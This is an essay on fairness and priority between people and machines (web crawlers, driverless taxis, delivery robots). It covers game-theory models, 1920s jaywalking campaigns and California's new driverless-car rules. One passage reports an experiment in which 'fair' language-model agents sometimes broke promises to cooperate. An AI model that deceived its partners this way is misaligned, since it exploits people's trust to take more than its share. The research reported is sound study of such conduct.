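When users crowd a shared site, nobody has a reason to give way to a party that insists, as they would in the hawk–dove game. Suppose ten crawlers share a site. Each gains 3 by fetching at full speed, but this slows the site and reduces every crawler's payoff by 1, including its own. Each crawler therefore gains a net 2 from fetching at full speed whatever the others do, but if all ten do it, each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7. This is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, so the harshness of conflict cannot determine who holds back. Restraint has to come from somebody outside the game who can deny access or charge for it.

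Expectations still matter between website owners and crawler operators, because each side can watch the other and respond. Owners who expect crawlers to follow their rules leave their sites open, and operators who expect continued access have a reason to follow those rules. If that trust breaks down, owners may block crawlers and operators may disguise them to get in, which gives owners more reason to block. That pattern can be just as stable, even if most owners and operators preferred the earlier one.

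In adaptive play, people learn from a record of past encounters, but a reader with a slow page cannot tell whether crawlers, other readers or a fault caused the delay. An author whose paper is stuck in arXiv moderation doesn't know whose submissions came first. Neither can learn to expect machines to take priority or discourage them by refusing to yield. A reader who gives up and closes the page still frees capacity for the crawlers. Machines can therefore take priority even if the people they displace have no convention of yielding to them. That priority may be easier to reverse than a habit of waiting for cars, because a website owner or arXiv can change who gets access without first changing what the public expects.

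## Designs tested for fairness

The operator of a fleet or a website can change its rules quickly, so it helps to know which rules would share priority fairly. Researchers have analysed several, mostly in mathematical models. Turn-taking gives everyone the same share, but a group that already favours some of its members may never reach it. Machines that always give way can teach people to push, and making the machines firmer tends to shift the benefit from people to the machines' side. Researchers have tested only two of the ideas with human participants: machines designed to serve their own interests as well as their partner's, and vehicles that their owners program in advance.

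### Keeping count of favours

Santos-Lang and Homan devised MAD Chairs, a game with more players than chairs. All players pick a chair at the same time, and a player wins the round only if nobody else picks the same one. Nobody can sit out, so with three players and two chairs, at most one player wins. "MAD" stands for mutually assured destruction, because players who cannot get a chair of their own can still keep someone else from winning.

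Taking turns requires a record of who has gone without. Suppose Ann wins a round and Ben loses it. Ann's debt goes up by the chance that Ben had of winning, estimated from past play, and Ben's debt goes down by the same amount. If both win or both lose, nothing changes between them as long as their chances were equal. With three equally good players, each has a chance of one third, and three rounds of turn-taking bring everyone back to zero:

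| | Ann's debt | Ben's debt | Cara's debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After Ann wins** | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| **After Ben wins** | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 |
| **After Cara wins** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative number means the others owe that player. Under the turn-taking rule, the players with the least debt each get a chair to themselves, and those with the most debt crowd onto the last chair and lose. The caste rule does the opposite, so Ann, who won first, wins every time.

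A player gains nothing by being the only one to break either rule. Under the caste rule, Ben and Cara each lose wherever they sit, because the other two players already occupy both chairs. Under turn-taking, players whose turn it is to lose build up credit for later by following the rule.

The formula undervalues favours from people who keep losing. When someone loses every round, their estimated chance of winning falls close to zero, so each further loss adds almost nothing to what the others owe them. On a street where people always wait for cars, these accounts would soon record hardly any new debt to the people waiting. Counting every wait equally would avoid this.

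The same weighting allows what Santos-Lang and Homan call gaslighting, in which a group makes one player look unable to learn the rule. When it is Cara's turn to win, whichever of Ann and Ben has more debt takes her chair. That player was going to lose the round anyway, but now Cara loses too. Once her record makes her look unable to learn, the others stop reserving a chair for her, and Ann and Ben each win half the rounds instead of a third. Cara can defend herself by sitting on the chair of the weaker of the two, which gives that player a reason to side with her. Gaslighting can also hurt the players who do it. With five players and three chairs, if one player really does always pick the same chair, the other four can each win half the time by taking turns, but if three of them gaslight the fourth, those three each win only a third of the time.

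People could be excluded in the same way without anyone intending it. A car's software may classify a pedestrian who hesitates, or a blind person who cannot see whose turn it is, as someone who never takes a turn. The turn-taking rule offers some protection because it still occasionally reserves a chair for players whose record is no better than that of someone who cannot learn.

### Why the losers cannot simply switch

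Santos-Lang and Homan argue that turn-taking is the better strategy, and that a machine that kept people in a lower caste would therefore lack intelligence. Their proof starts with the lowest-ranked player who follows the caste rule. That player switches to turn-taking because they would win more often if everyone took turns. The same argument then repeats until everyone has switched.

The proof compares carrying on as before with everybody taking turns, which no single player can bring about. Suppose Ann always wins and only Cara switches. The turn-taking rule sends the player with the least debt to the most popular chair, where Cara and Ben have been losing all along, so nothing changes. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that if Cara switches, all the others who are not yet taking turns will too, including Ann, who would go from winning every round to winning one in three.

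In the version with five players, four chairs and a $10 prize, three players win each round under either rule. Under caste, the same three earn $10 every round, while under turn-taking everyone averages $6. Turn-taking is therefore as efficient as caste and much fairer, but the three at the top each lose an average of $4 a round by adopting it. If machines held those places, their owners would need some other reason to give them up. Santos-Lang and Homan acknowledge that the theorem compares turn-taking only with caste and does not establish that turn-taking beats every other rule.

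They also gave five language models the results of three earlier rounds and asked which buttons five players should press when there were only four. The advice from GPT-4o mini and QwQ-32B-Preview did not even produce as many winners as possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came up with the caste rule. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking suggested a fixed rotation, which is fair among players who stay but lets others gain by joining or leaving at the right moment. DeepSeek-V3 could not justify its rule convincingly. This was a preliminary test of models that are now far behind the best, and each model advised all the players at once, so it never had to compete for a button.

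On a street, tracking the favours owed to each person would require cars to recognise individual cyclists, which many people would object to. A fleet could instead keep one count for each narrow place and give way whenever people in general were owed a turn. The person who benefits might not be the one who waited, but the shares would even out over many encounters. The cars would also have to show whose turn it was. In the experiments with remote-controlled cars, drivers took turns far more often when they could send each other two simple messages.

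### Generous, strict and fair machines

A fleet that takes turns with people still has to deal with those who never reciprocate. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) examines whether machines should help such people anyway. In its model, simulated people play the prisoner's dilemma and sometimes copy one another. Helping a partner costs the helper c and gives the partner b. "Samaritan" machines help everyone, while "discriminatory" machines help only people who help.

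The answer depends on β, the model's measure of how much people care about success when they decide whom to copy. If someone earns 1 more than you, you copy them with a probability of 52 per cent when β is 0.1 and 99 per cent when β is 5.

A Samaritan machine never makes it pay to help. A selfish person gets b from it, and a helpful one gets b − c. Its only influence is as an example that people may copy. A discriminatory machine gives selfish people nothing. If such machines make up a share α of everyone's partners, a helpful person earns αb − c more than a selfish one, so helping pays once α is greater than c/b. For a very large population with b = 2 and c = 1, the model's equations give these long-run percentages of people who help:

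| Share of machines | β | With Samaritan machines | With discriminatory machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 10% | 5 | less than 0.1 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 1 | 87 | 100 |
| 60% | 5 | 1 | 100 |

In their calculations for 100 people, Booker and colleagues likewise found that Samaritan machines did better when β was low and discriminatory ones did better when it was high. The case for Samaritans assumes that people copy a machine as readily as they copy each other. If nobody copied machines, every figure in the Samaritan column would be zero. The American players exploited a cooperative AI without feeling guilty, so there is little reason to expect much copying. The problem with discriminatory machines is that they must know in advance what each person intends to do.

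*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the bargaining game in which one side proposes a split and the other can refuse it, leaving both with nothing. The model has 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, who never swap roles. Proposers offer either half or a tenth. A proposer who offers a tenth keeps 90 per cent if the receiver accepts, so offering half earns more on average once more than 44 per cent of receivers refuse a tenth.

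Strict machines in the receiving role help raise that percentage. Generous machines in the proposing role do not, because they offer half even to people who would accept a tenth. When people almost always copied whoever was doing best, generous proposers had no effect, while about 58 strict receivers were enough to make both human groups fair. About eight discriminatory proposers, which offered half to people who would refuse less and a tenth to everyone else, achieved the same result.

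That is very few machines, but they achieve fairness by giving the least to those who ask for the least. At a crossing, a car that worked this way would stop for people who stride out and drive past those who hang back, much like the Waymos that Geoffrey Fowler encountered. Older people, children and anyone else especially vulnerable in a collision would lose most. Strict receivers treat everyone alike, but on a road, refusing a bad deal would mean risking a crash.

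Discriminatory proposers were also less reliable. Across many combinations of payoffs, numbers of machines and values of β, they led to near-complete fairness in about half the cases, compared with about 88 per cent for unconditional machines. Some of the difference arises because the unconditional tests often combined generous proposers with strict receivers, and so used more machines.

Even a well-meant design can leave people unable to make deals with each other. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) describes a simulated population in which about a tenth of people's encounters were with machines. The machines offered each person the least that person would accept, and were more likely to accept higher offers. Depending on people's starting habits, the population ended up in one of three states: everyone became fair, everyone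 stayed selfish, or people dealt fairly with machines but not with each other. In the third state, demands kept rising because the machines gave more to people who demanded more, but people's own offers rose only as far as the machines required. People then refused each other's offers and could make deals only with machines.

A small change to the design removed the third outcome. That outcome appeared in simulations where the machines were equally likely to accept or reject an offer of a quarter of the sum. When the machines were instead equally likely to accept or reject an offer of half, only the fair and selfish outcomes remained. A designer would be unlikely to predict this from watching one person deal with one machine.

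*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,152 participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, exchanging messages with a new partner before each round. In the main setting, participants knew whether the partner was a person or a machine. They cooperated about as much with a "fair" language-model agent as with other people. This agent weighed the common interest against its own and slightly favoured its own. Participants cooperated less with a selfish agent and with one that always cooperated.

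The fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then did not. People cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises, but the three types of agent also differed in how they talked and played. The result therefore does not show that broken promises made people cooperate, and it does not give operators a reason to let agents cheat a little. It does count against the idea that a machine must always give way to be treated well. However, Wang and colleagues measured cooperation, and a machine that slightly favours itself could win people's cooperation and still end up with more than its share.

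### Caution that people learn to exploit

Engineers often design a self-driving car to stay safe even if the other driver does the worst possible thing. Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, show how this can make roads more dangerous once drivers get used to it. They simulated a person and an automated car meeting on a narrow road with loose gravel beside it. In one version, the rewards and risks were as follows:

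| | Person's reward | Car's reward | Chance of a harmful event |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both careful** | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0.00078 |
| **Only the car careful** | 96.8 | 17.9 | 0.00109 |
| **Only the person careful** | 17.9 | 96.8 | 0.00109 |
| **Both aggressive** | −69.2 | −69.2 | 0.00147 |

If the car is always careful, an aggressive driver scores 96.8 and a careful one 65.5. Drivers in the model gradually move towards whichever behaviour scores higher, so they all end up aggressive. The risk is then 40 per cent higher than when both sides are careful. The drivers don't respond to this because harmful events are too rare for them to learn the risk from experience.

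The alternative controller keeps track of how often people are careful and adjusts how often the car is. Its rule is

car's rate of caution = L − G × (target rate for people − current rate for people),

where G is a positive constant that sets how strongly the car reacts. L is the rate of caution at which careful and aggressive driving pay people equally well, which is 74 per cent here. If people drive more aggressively than the target, the car is careful less than 74 per cent of the time. Aggression then pays less than caution, and people drift back. With the rewards in the table, the target is for every person to be careful, and the car settles at 74 per cent.

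Compared with a car that is always careful, this lowers the risk by about a fifth and raises the combined reward by about a tenth. But it also leaves the car better off than people, whose average reward falls from 97 to 53 while the car's rises from 18 to 74. If both were always careful, each would get 65.5.

In the example, no fixed rate of caution by the car avoids this. If the car is careful more than 74 per cent of the time, people do better by being aggressive. At 74 per cent, a careful person gets 53 on average, and less at any lower rate. A fairer result would need something outside the model, such as drivers who care about safety or courtesy, or a penalty for aggressive driving that does not depend on the car.

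Zhang and colleagues tested the controller only on simulated drivers, and its benefit depends on the situation. In high-speed lane changes, for example, they say the risk is lowest if one side yields and the other doesn't. In that case, a car that is always careful is already as safe as possible, even after people have learned to take advantage of it.

### Efficient rules that leave open who waits

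The controller aims to maximise the combined reward while keeping the risk below a limit. In the version of the simulation for high-speed lane changes, the combined reward is highest, at 138, when exactly one side yields. The reward and the risk are the same whether cars always yield to people or people always yield to cars, and both conventions are stable in the model, so the controller's aim doesn't favour either. A designer who wants a people-first convention has to build it into the aim, for example by requiring a minimum share for people.

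The same thing happens when a computer searches for stable rules from scratch. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that monitors simulated cars at a junction. Whenever two cars collide, it creates several possible rules for that situation and assigns them to different cars. A car scores 0 for a collision, 0.7 for stopping safely and 1 for driving on safely. Rules whose users score above average then spread.

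When one of two cars had to stop, the population adopted "give way to the right" and "give way to the left" about equally often over 1,000 runs. Either rule is fair between cars, because each car is sometimes on the favoured side. A rule based on who is a person and who is a machine would always favour the same one, and with the same scores the program would presumably favour machines in about half of the runs.

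The score for stopping mattered more than anything the program discovered. When Morales and colleagues made stopping as bad as a collision, the cars settled on never giving way. When they made it as good as driving on, the cars always gave way to each other, which prevented collisions but also stopped traffic. Someone has to decide how much a few seconds' delay matters and whether a pedestrian's delay counts as much as a passenger's.

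### Choosing whom to deal with

Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding the bullies*, studied whether staying away from bullies is enough to protect a convention in the hawk–dove game. Their simulated players visit each other, and without bullies they settle on a rule such as "the visitor insists and the host gives way", with the roles changing from visit to visit.

The model then ranks the players by strength. If one player insists and the other gives way, the first gets 1 and the second gets 0.4. If both give way, each gets 0.6. If both insist, the stronger player gets f and the weaker one gets nothing. Once f reaches 0.4, the strongest player does at least as well by insisting, whatever the other does, and stops following the convention.

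When 20 players met at random, the convention broke down completely at an f of about 0.7, and the stronger half always insisted while the weaker half always gave way. When players could learn whom to visit, they stopped visiting the bullies, and most players kept to the convention even at the highest values of f. At most about a fifth became outright bullies. Learning whom to visit preserved the convention even when players were very slow to change whom they visited.

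In a third version, a player's rank depended on past winnings. Bullies lost their visitors, then their income and finally their rank. They then learned to give way again. Other players rose and became bullies in turn, and over the long run all players earned the same.

A taxi fleet would escape most of this pressure. Bullies in the model lose their visitors, but they can still visit anyone they like, and their hosts usually give way. A driverless taxi is like a visitor because it comes down the street whether or not the cyclist wants to meet it. A cyclist who can recognise the cars may avoid a collision, but not the encounter. Taking another route might help while the fleet is small, but once it covers the whole city, there may be no street without its cars. Foley and colleagues say that bullies are a bigger problem where people cannot choose their partners.

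The fleet wouldn't necessarily lose income either. Its passengers can refuse to deal with the company, but they may prefer a car that pushes ahead, and the cyclist who has to wait isn't a customer. Partner choice is more promising online, where a website owner can turn away a crawler that ignores the rules.

### Who programs the machine

Most of these designs leave open who decides how assertive a machine should be. If owners decided, their cars might drive more considerately than people do. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch gave volunteers a social dilemma involving cars, in which each person could gain by being selfish but everyone did better if all cooperated. People who programmed their cars in advance chose more cooperative behaviour than people who decided as drivers. The study had 1,225 volunteers, according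 to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

The researchers think the difference arises because people who write instructions ahead of time focus less on the immediate reward for being selfish. Gratch said in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that they had expected the opposite, because earlier work on human go-betweens suggested that acting through a representative might make people care less about others. The effect also appeared in an abstract dilemma without cars. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) had earlier reported four studies in which people made fairer decisions in bargaining tasks when an agent acted for them.

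*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports a similar result for groups that had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when agents played on their behalf, although the benefit was smaller when groups mixed people and agents. Participants also wrongly expected the agents to contribute less. People who expect this might program their own agents to be less generous, especially since personal experience affected how people programmed the cars in the earlier experiments.

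The owners made the decisions in the car experiments, but Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* points out that in practice governments, manufacturers and owners with competing interests may share them. In a driverless taxi service, the company decides, and it has a strong incentive to monitor journey times. Programming the cars in advance made selfish rewards less noticeable to the volunteers, but a manager who compares average journey times every week will notice them more.

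More assertive driving may save little time. If it cut ten seconds from each of Waymo's 500,000 weekly trips, the company would gain about 1,400 hours of driving a week, roughly the output of eight cars running day and night, or about 0.2 per cent of its fleet. Passengers' impatience with a car that gets stuck is probably a stronger motive, but a car can avoid getting stuck without pushing ahead of pedestrians.

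The volunteers also had a reason for restraint that a taxi company lacks, because each did worse if the others programmed their cars selfishly. A test closer to the company's situation would pay participants according to how quickly their fleet completes its trips, while other people wait.

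## Laws and public rules on priority

In 1910, people walked, traded and played in American city streets, and most residents expected drivers to look out for people on foot. By 1930, most agreed that a pedestrian who got in a car's way was at fault. Drivers could force pedestrians aside, but motoring groups also spent years changing the law and public opinion. Regulators now face a similar choice about driverless cars and delivery robots, but most of their rules for driverless cars limit danger without settling who goes first.

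### How cars took over American streets

*Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) traces the change in street priority through the history of the word "jaywalker". Around 1910, even many motorists would have agreed that streets were not for fast driving, and that anyone who drove faster than a horse-drawn vehicle was to blame for the consequences. The law was mostly consistent with this view. In 1906, the median state speed limit for cities was ten miles per hour. Judges usually upheld pedestrians' right to cross where they liked, and a safety expert remarked in 1923 that juries almost always gave pedestrians the benefit of the doubt.

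Drivers still went faster. Traffic accidents probably killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the decade before. About three quarters of the dead in cities were pedestrians, and half of those pedestrians were children under 16, according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*.

Low speed limits were almost impossible to enforce, so some residents wanted cars to have built-in limits. In Cincinnati, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions in 1923 for a device that would shut off a car's engine at 25 miles per hour. Local car businesses paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected the plan by seven to one. Norton argues that the industry learned from this scare, more than from any other, that it had to change what people thought streets were for.

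Efforts to keep pedestrians out of the roadway relied mostly on publicity and ridicule, since fines and painted crossings had achieved little. When police in Kansas City tried to enforce the rule, some women hit them with their parasols. Motoring groups and safety campaigners took up "jaywalker", an insult that likened the pedestrian to a country bumpkin. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people that they were jaywalking, and in New York a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. The carmakers' trade association sent newspapers forms to fill in after each accident and sent back statistics on who was to blame. Before the first forms had come back, its spokesman, George Graham, announced that pedestrians were usually at fault. Five large newspapers used the word "jaywalker" in more articles in 1924 than in all the years up to 1922.

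In Los Angeles, a commission dominated by motoring groups hired a doctoral student, Miller McClintock, to draft a traffic ordinance, which took effect in January 1925. It required downtown pedestrians to keep to the crossings and obey the signals. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while radio stations explained the rules every night. Police then blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that bystanders would laugh at them. Within a year a reporter found that pedestrians were obeying the signals, and other cities copied the ordinance.

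### Force and persuasion

The hawk–dove model explains part of this without reference to lobbying. Pedestrians who insisted on going first risked death, while drivers risked only a dented car, so pedestrians learned to wait. Norton describes parents teaching their children to look both ways while custom and the courts still favoured pedestrians. The Los Angeles ordinance gave pedestrians the right to stop cars at crossings without signals by raising a hand. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that nobody was hurt, because no pedestrian believed the cars would stop and nobody tried it.

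After twenty years of dangerous encounters with cars, many people still saw the car as an intruder and were not persuaded that they ought to wait for it. They could still act on that belief as jurors, voters and petitioners. The lobbying targeted this power, helped to block limits on cars, and turned waiting from a sensible precaution into a duty. On this reading, people waited mostly because of many small encounters with cars, and organised pressure accounts for much of the law and the blame.

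It is hard to tell how much of the second part would have happened anyway. Norton documents the campaigns thoroughly, but he does not compare cities that had strong campaigns with similar cities that had weak ones. Car ownership was also spreading, so more voters stood to gain from fast streets. Seven to one is a large margin to attribute to advertising, and the automobile club's organiser, E. B. Lefferts, admitted that pedestrian control was easy to sell to people already "motor-minded".

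The spread of car ownership matters for the comparison with machines because, on Sugden's account, a rule gains moral force when its followers benefit from others following it. A pedestrian in 1925 might own a car by 1928 and enjoy the priority he had resented. People share a driverless taxi's priority only while they ride in it. If most residents ride regularly, disapproval of people who get in the way could develop much as it did in the 1920s. If only a minority can afford to, that disapproval would probably need more help from publicity.

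### Repealing an offence

Several American states and cities have recently stopped punishing jaywalking. California's Freedom to Walk Act, in force since 2023, lets police stop someone for crossing outside a crosswalk only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of collision. New York City legalised jaywalking in 2024. Supporters in both places argued mainly that police had used the old laws unfairly, especially against Black and Latino people.

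Neither reform gave back the priority that pedestrians had lost. In California, a person who crosses in the middle of a block must still yield to any car close enough to be an immediate hazard, and New York kept a similar duty. The reforms removed the pedestrian's risk of a fine without giving drivers a new reason to stop. With the payoffs in the skip example, a careful person still waits after a small fine for insisting is removed. To reverse the convention, a city would have to change what the cars do. In the 1920s that meant retraining millions of drivers or fitting a device to every engine, but a single software update could be enough for a driverless fleet.

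### What California can do to a fleet

Until 1 July 2026, police in California could not ticket a driverless car because there was no driver to receive the ticket. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), told the Miami Herald that new rules would close this gap. Since that date, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thinks the car put someone in danger. The DMV can then demand the car's video and sensor data.

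The notice carries no fine. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, points out that a human driver would have to pay a fine and could lose their licence after enough violations. It adds that it is unclear what the DMV will do with a notice. The department says repeated or severe violations can lead to gradually tougher measures, up to the loss of the permit, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Waymo said only that it was reviewing the rules, ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports.

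Even a modest fine could have changed the company's calculation. If driving past a waiting pedestrian saves ten seconds and an hour of a taxi's time is worth $30, the company gains about 8 cents each time. A $200 fine would offset that gain if police caught one violation in 2,400. Without a fine, the calculation depends on whether the company expects the DMV to act.

The DMV can at least act in smaller steps now. Under the 2018 rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did. A company could reasonably doubt that the state would shut down its whole service because its cars were too assertive at crossings. The department can now also reduce a company's fleet, shorten its hours, close certain areas to it or require a person in the car, so a threat to take fifty cars off the road for failing to yield is easier to believe.

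Ordinary people cannot issue notices, but the DMV may question a company after receiving a credible report from the public or seeing an incident on a public website. A company that does not answer can lose its permit. Geoffrey Fowler's recordings of Waymos driving past him at a crossing would seem to be grounds for such questions. However, the DMV decides whether to follow up a report, and a pedestrian who gives up and waits is unlikely to file one.

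The largest gap concerns driving style. A company needs the DMV's approval before it makes certain changes, and how readily its cars yield is not on the list:

| Change to the service | Does the list require approval first? |
|---|---|
| Driving in a new area or on a new type of road | Yes |
| Raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour | Yes |
| Operating at different hours | Yes |
| Adding a new model of car | Yes |
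| Moving off sooner behind a pedestrian | No |
| Stopping only for pedestrians who keep walking | No |

The company must certify that its cars are designed to obey traffic law, so the last change could still be illegal at a marked crossing. But Waymo could make its cars "confidently assertive" without asking permission, and the rules do not require it to disclose the settings. Companies with a commercial permit regularly report collisions, system failures, miles driven and cars that get stuck in a lane and need a person to move them, but they do not have to report yielding. An operator that wants good figures therefore has a reason to keep its cars from getting stuck, but the figures give it no reason to let more people cross.

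The DMV could ask companies to report how often their cars and pedestrians arrive at a crossing together, and how often each goes first. It could then review any update that shifts the second figure by more than a set amount. This would be better than requiring approval for every update, which would delay safety fixes.

### The freeway ban

In November 2026 the DMV used its new powers against Waymo. On 5 November three of the company's cars entered a section of Highway 101 that road crews had closed. The next day another tried to overtake police cars that were weaving across Interstate 280 to hold back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 11 November the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways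 in its other markets as well.

California's DMV argued that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated incidents and that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101. Both statements may be accurate, but the department had the better argument. A good average over millions of miles does not protect road workers, who rely on every car staying outside the cones.

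Waymo's assurance that it could correct the problem itself also became less credible. On 6 November it updated its software to keep the cars out of closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, bringing the total since the start of October to eleven. On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One was for cars entering closed lanes, and the only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways. The other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had already fixed with a software update (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

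Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, suggests that these failures occurred because the software failed to interpret an improvised situation that any human driver would have approached with caution. Assertiveness probably had little to do with them, but the effect on the officer in front of the car was the same as if it had been programmed to go first.

The ban shows that a regulator can penalize a company within days for cars that insist on priority, even when nobody has been injured. It also shifts the burden of proof to Waymo, which did not need approval for its update of 6 November but must now satisfy the DMV that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to the freeway. The company can ask for a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days, but the ban stays in force meanwhile. The ban depended on a finding of serious danger,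 so the DMV could not use the same grounds against a fleet that makes thousands of pedestrians wait a few seconds longer but hurts none of them.

### Robots on the pavement

Lawmakers have been more explicit about delivery robots. Florida gives them the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that they must yield to pedestrians and not unreasonably interfere with them. A 2019 Texas law requires them to yield to all other traffic, including pedestrians, and not to obstruct it unreasonably. San Francisco went further in 2017, allowing only a handful of robots citywide for testing and requiring a human minder to stay close to each one.

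These rules put people-first conventions in writing. The ban on obstruction matters as much as the duty to yield, because a robot that stands still on a kerb ramp, like the one Emily Ackerman met in Pittsburgh, could count as giving way. However, people can disagree about what "unreasonably" means, and someone has to report the robot. A blind person who walks into one may not know which company owns it, and a large printed number would not help. It would help if the robot announced its operator when touched.

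A statute that requires robots to yield may not be enough to preserve pedestrians' priority. In 1910, custom, judges and juries favored American pedestrians, who still lost the roadway to cars. If companies later ask to run heavier or faster robots, people could learn to step aside even if the statute still requires the robots to yield.

### Safe, lawful or considerate

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets two main conditions for self-driving cars. They must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and their risk of breaking traffic law must be acceptably low. Neither condition directly covers who should wait for whom, but traffic law does in some situations. Drivers in Britain must give way to a person who has stepped onto a zebra crossing. Since 2022 the Highway Code has also advised drivers to let people cross a side road before turning into it. This is not a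 legal requirement, so a car that never did it might still count as lawful. Whether the car would count as careful and competent depends on how the government and the courts interpret that phrase.

Another weakness of a standard based on human drivers is that it allows a machine to rarely stop for someone waiting at the kerb wherever good drivers rarely do. If human drivers later pick up the machines' habits, the standard changes too.

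Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving similarly requires the vehicle to follow the traffic rules by itself and to put human life first when an accident is unavoidable. The ordinary German rule for zebra crossings is more useful for fairness. Drivers must let anyone cross who recognisably wants to, so they have to approach at moderate speed and wait if necessary. Fowler had to walk in front of a fast car to prove that he wanted to cross. When a car has already slowed down, a hesitant person has time to show that intention safely, though the software still has to recognise the signs.

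The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles also require them to obey local traffic law and adapt to surrounding traffic, for example by not disrupting its flow. The requirement to adapt could encourage a manufacturer to make its cars more assertive. But European manufacturers must check whether a software update affects anything the original approval covered and, if it does, have the approval extended. This gives regulators a chance to review such a change that California's list does not, although a slightly quicker start behind a pedestrian may not be enough to require an extension.

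All three systems therefore set priority mainly where existing traffic rules already do. This can protect people well at a marked crossing. No such rule covers the skip, so a machine that always went first there could be safe and lawful under all three systems, as long as the cyclist always stopped.

### Asking people to adapt

Officials with little power over automated vehicles can still advise the public. Texas bars its cities from regulating these vehicles, but when Waymo opened its service in San Antonio in March 2026, the city published a guide, *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (2026). The city advises cyclists to ride predictably and signal their turns, and reminds pedestrians that a marked crossing is the safest place to cross. It advises drivers not to tailgate the cars or cut in front of them, and warns that they may have to go around one that has stopped. It also advises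 everyone not to approach or touch a car, because this could confuse it.

Most of this is sensible whoever is driving, and it may prevent injuries. The request not to cut in also matters because drivers who exploit cautious cars give companies a reason to make the cars less cautious. But all the instructions are for people. The guide does not cover when a Waymo has to stop for a pedestrian, or whom to contact if it fails to.

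The cards that Boy Scouts handed out in 1921 similarly asked people to change because conditions were different. San Antonio's advice comes without the ridicule or the threat of arrest. One web page is unlikely to create a convention, but it does tell residents what to expect of each other around the cars. At almost no cost, the city could use the same page to tell people that a driverless car must yield to them in a crosswalk, and ask them to report any that does not. This would give Waymo a reason to care about the people its cars leave waiting.
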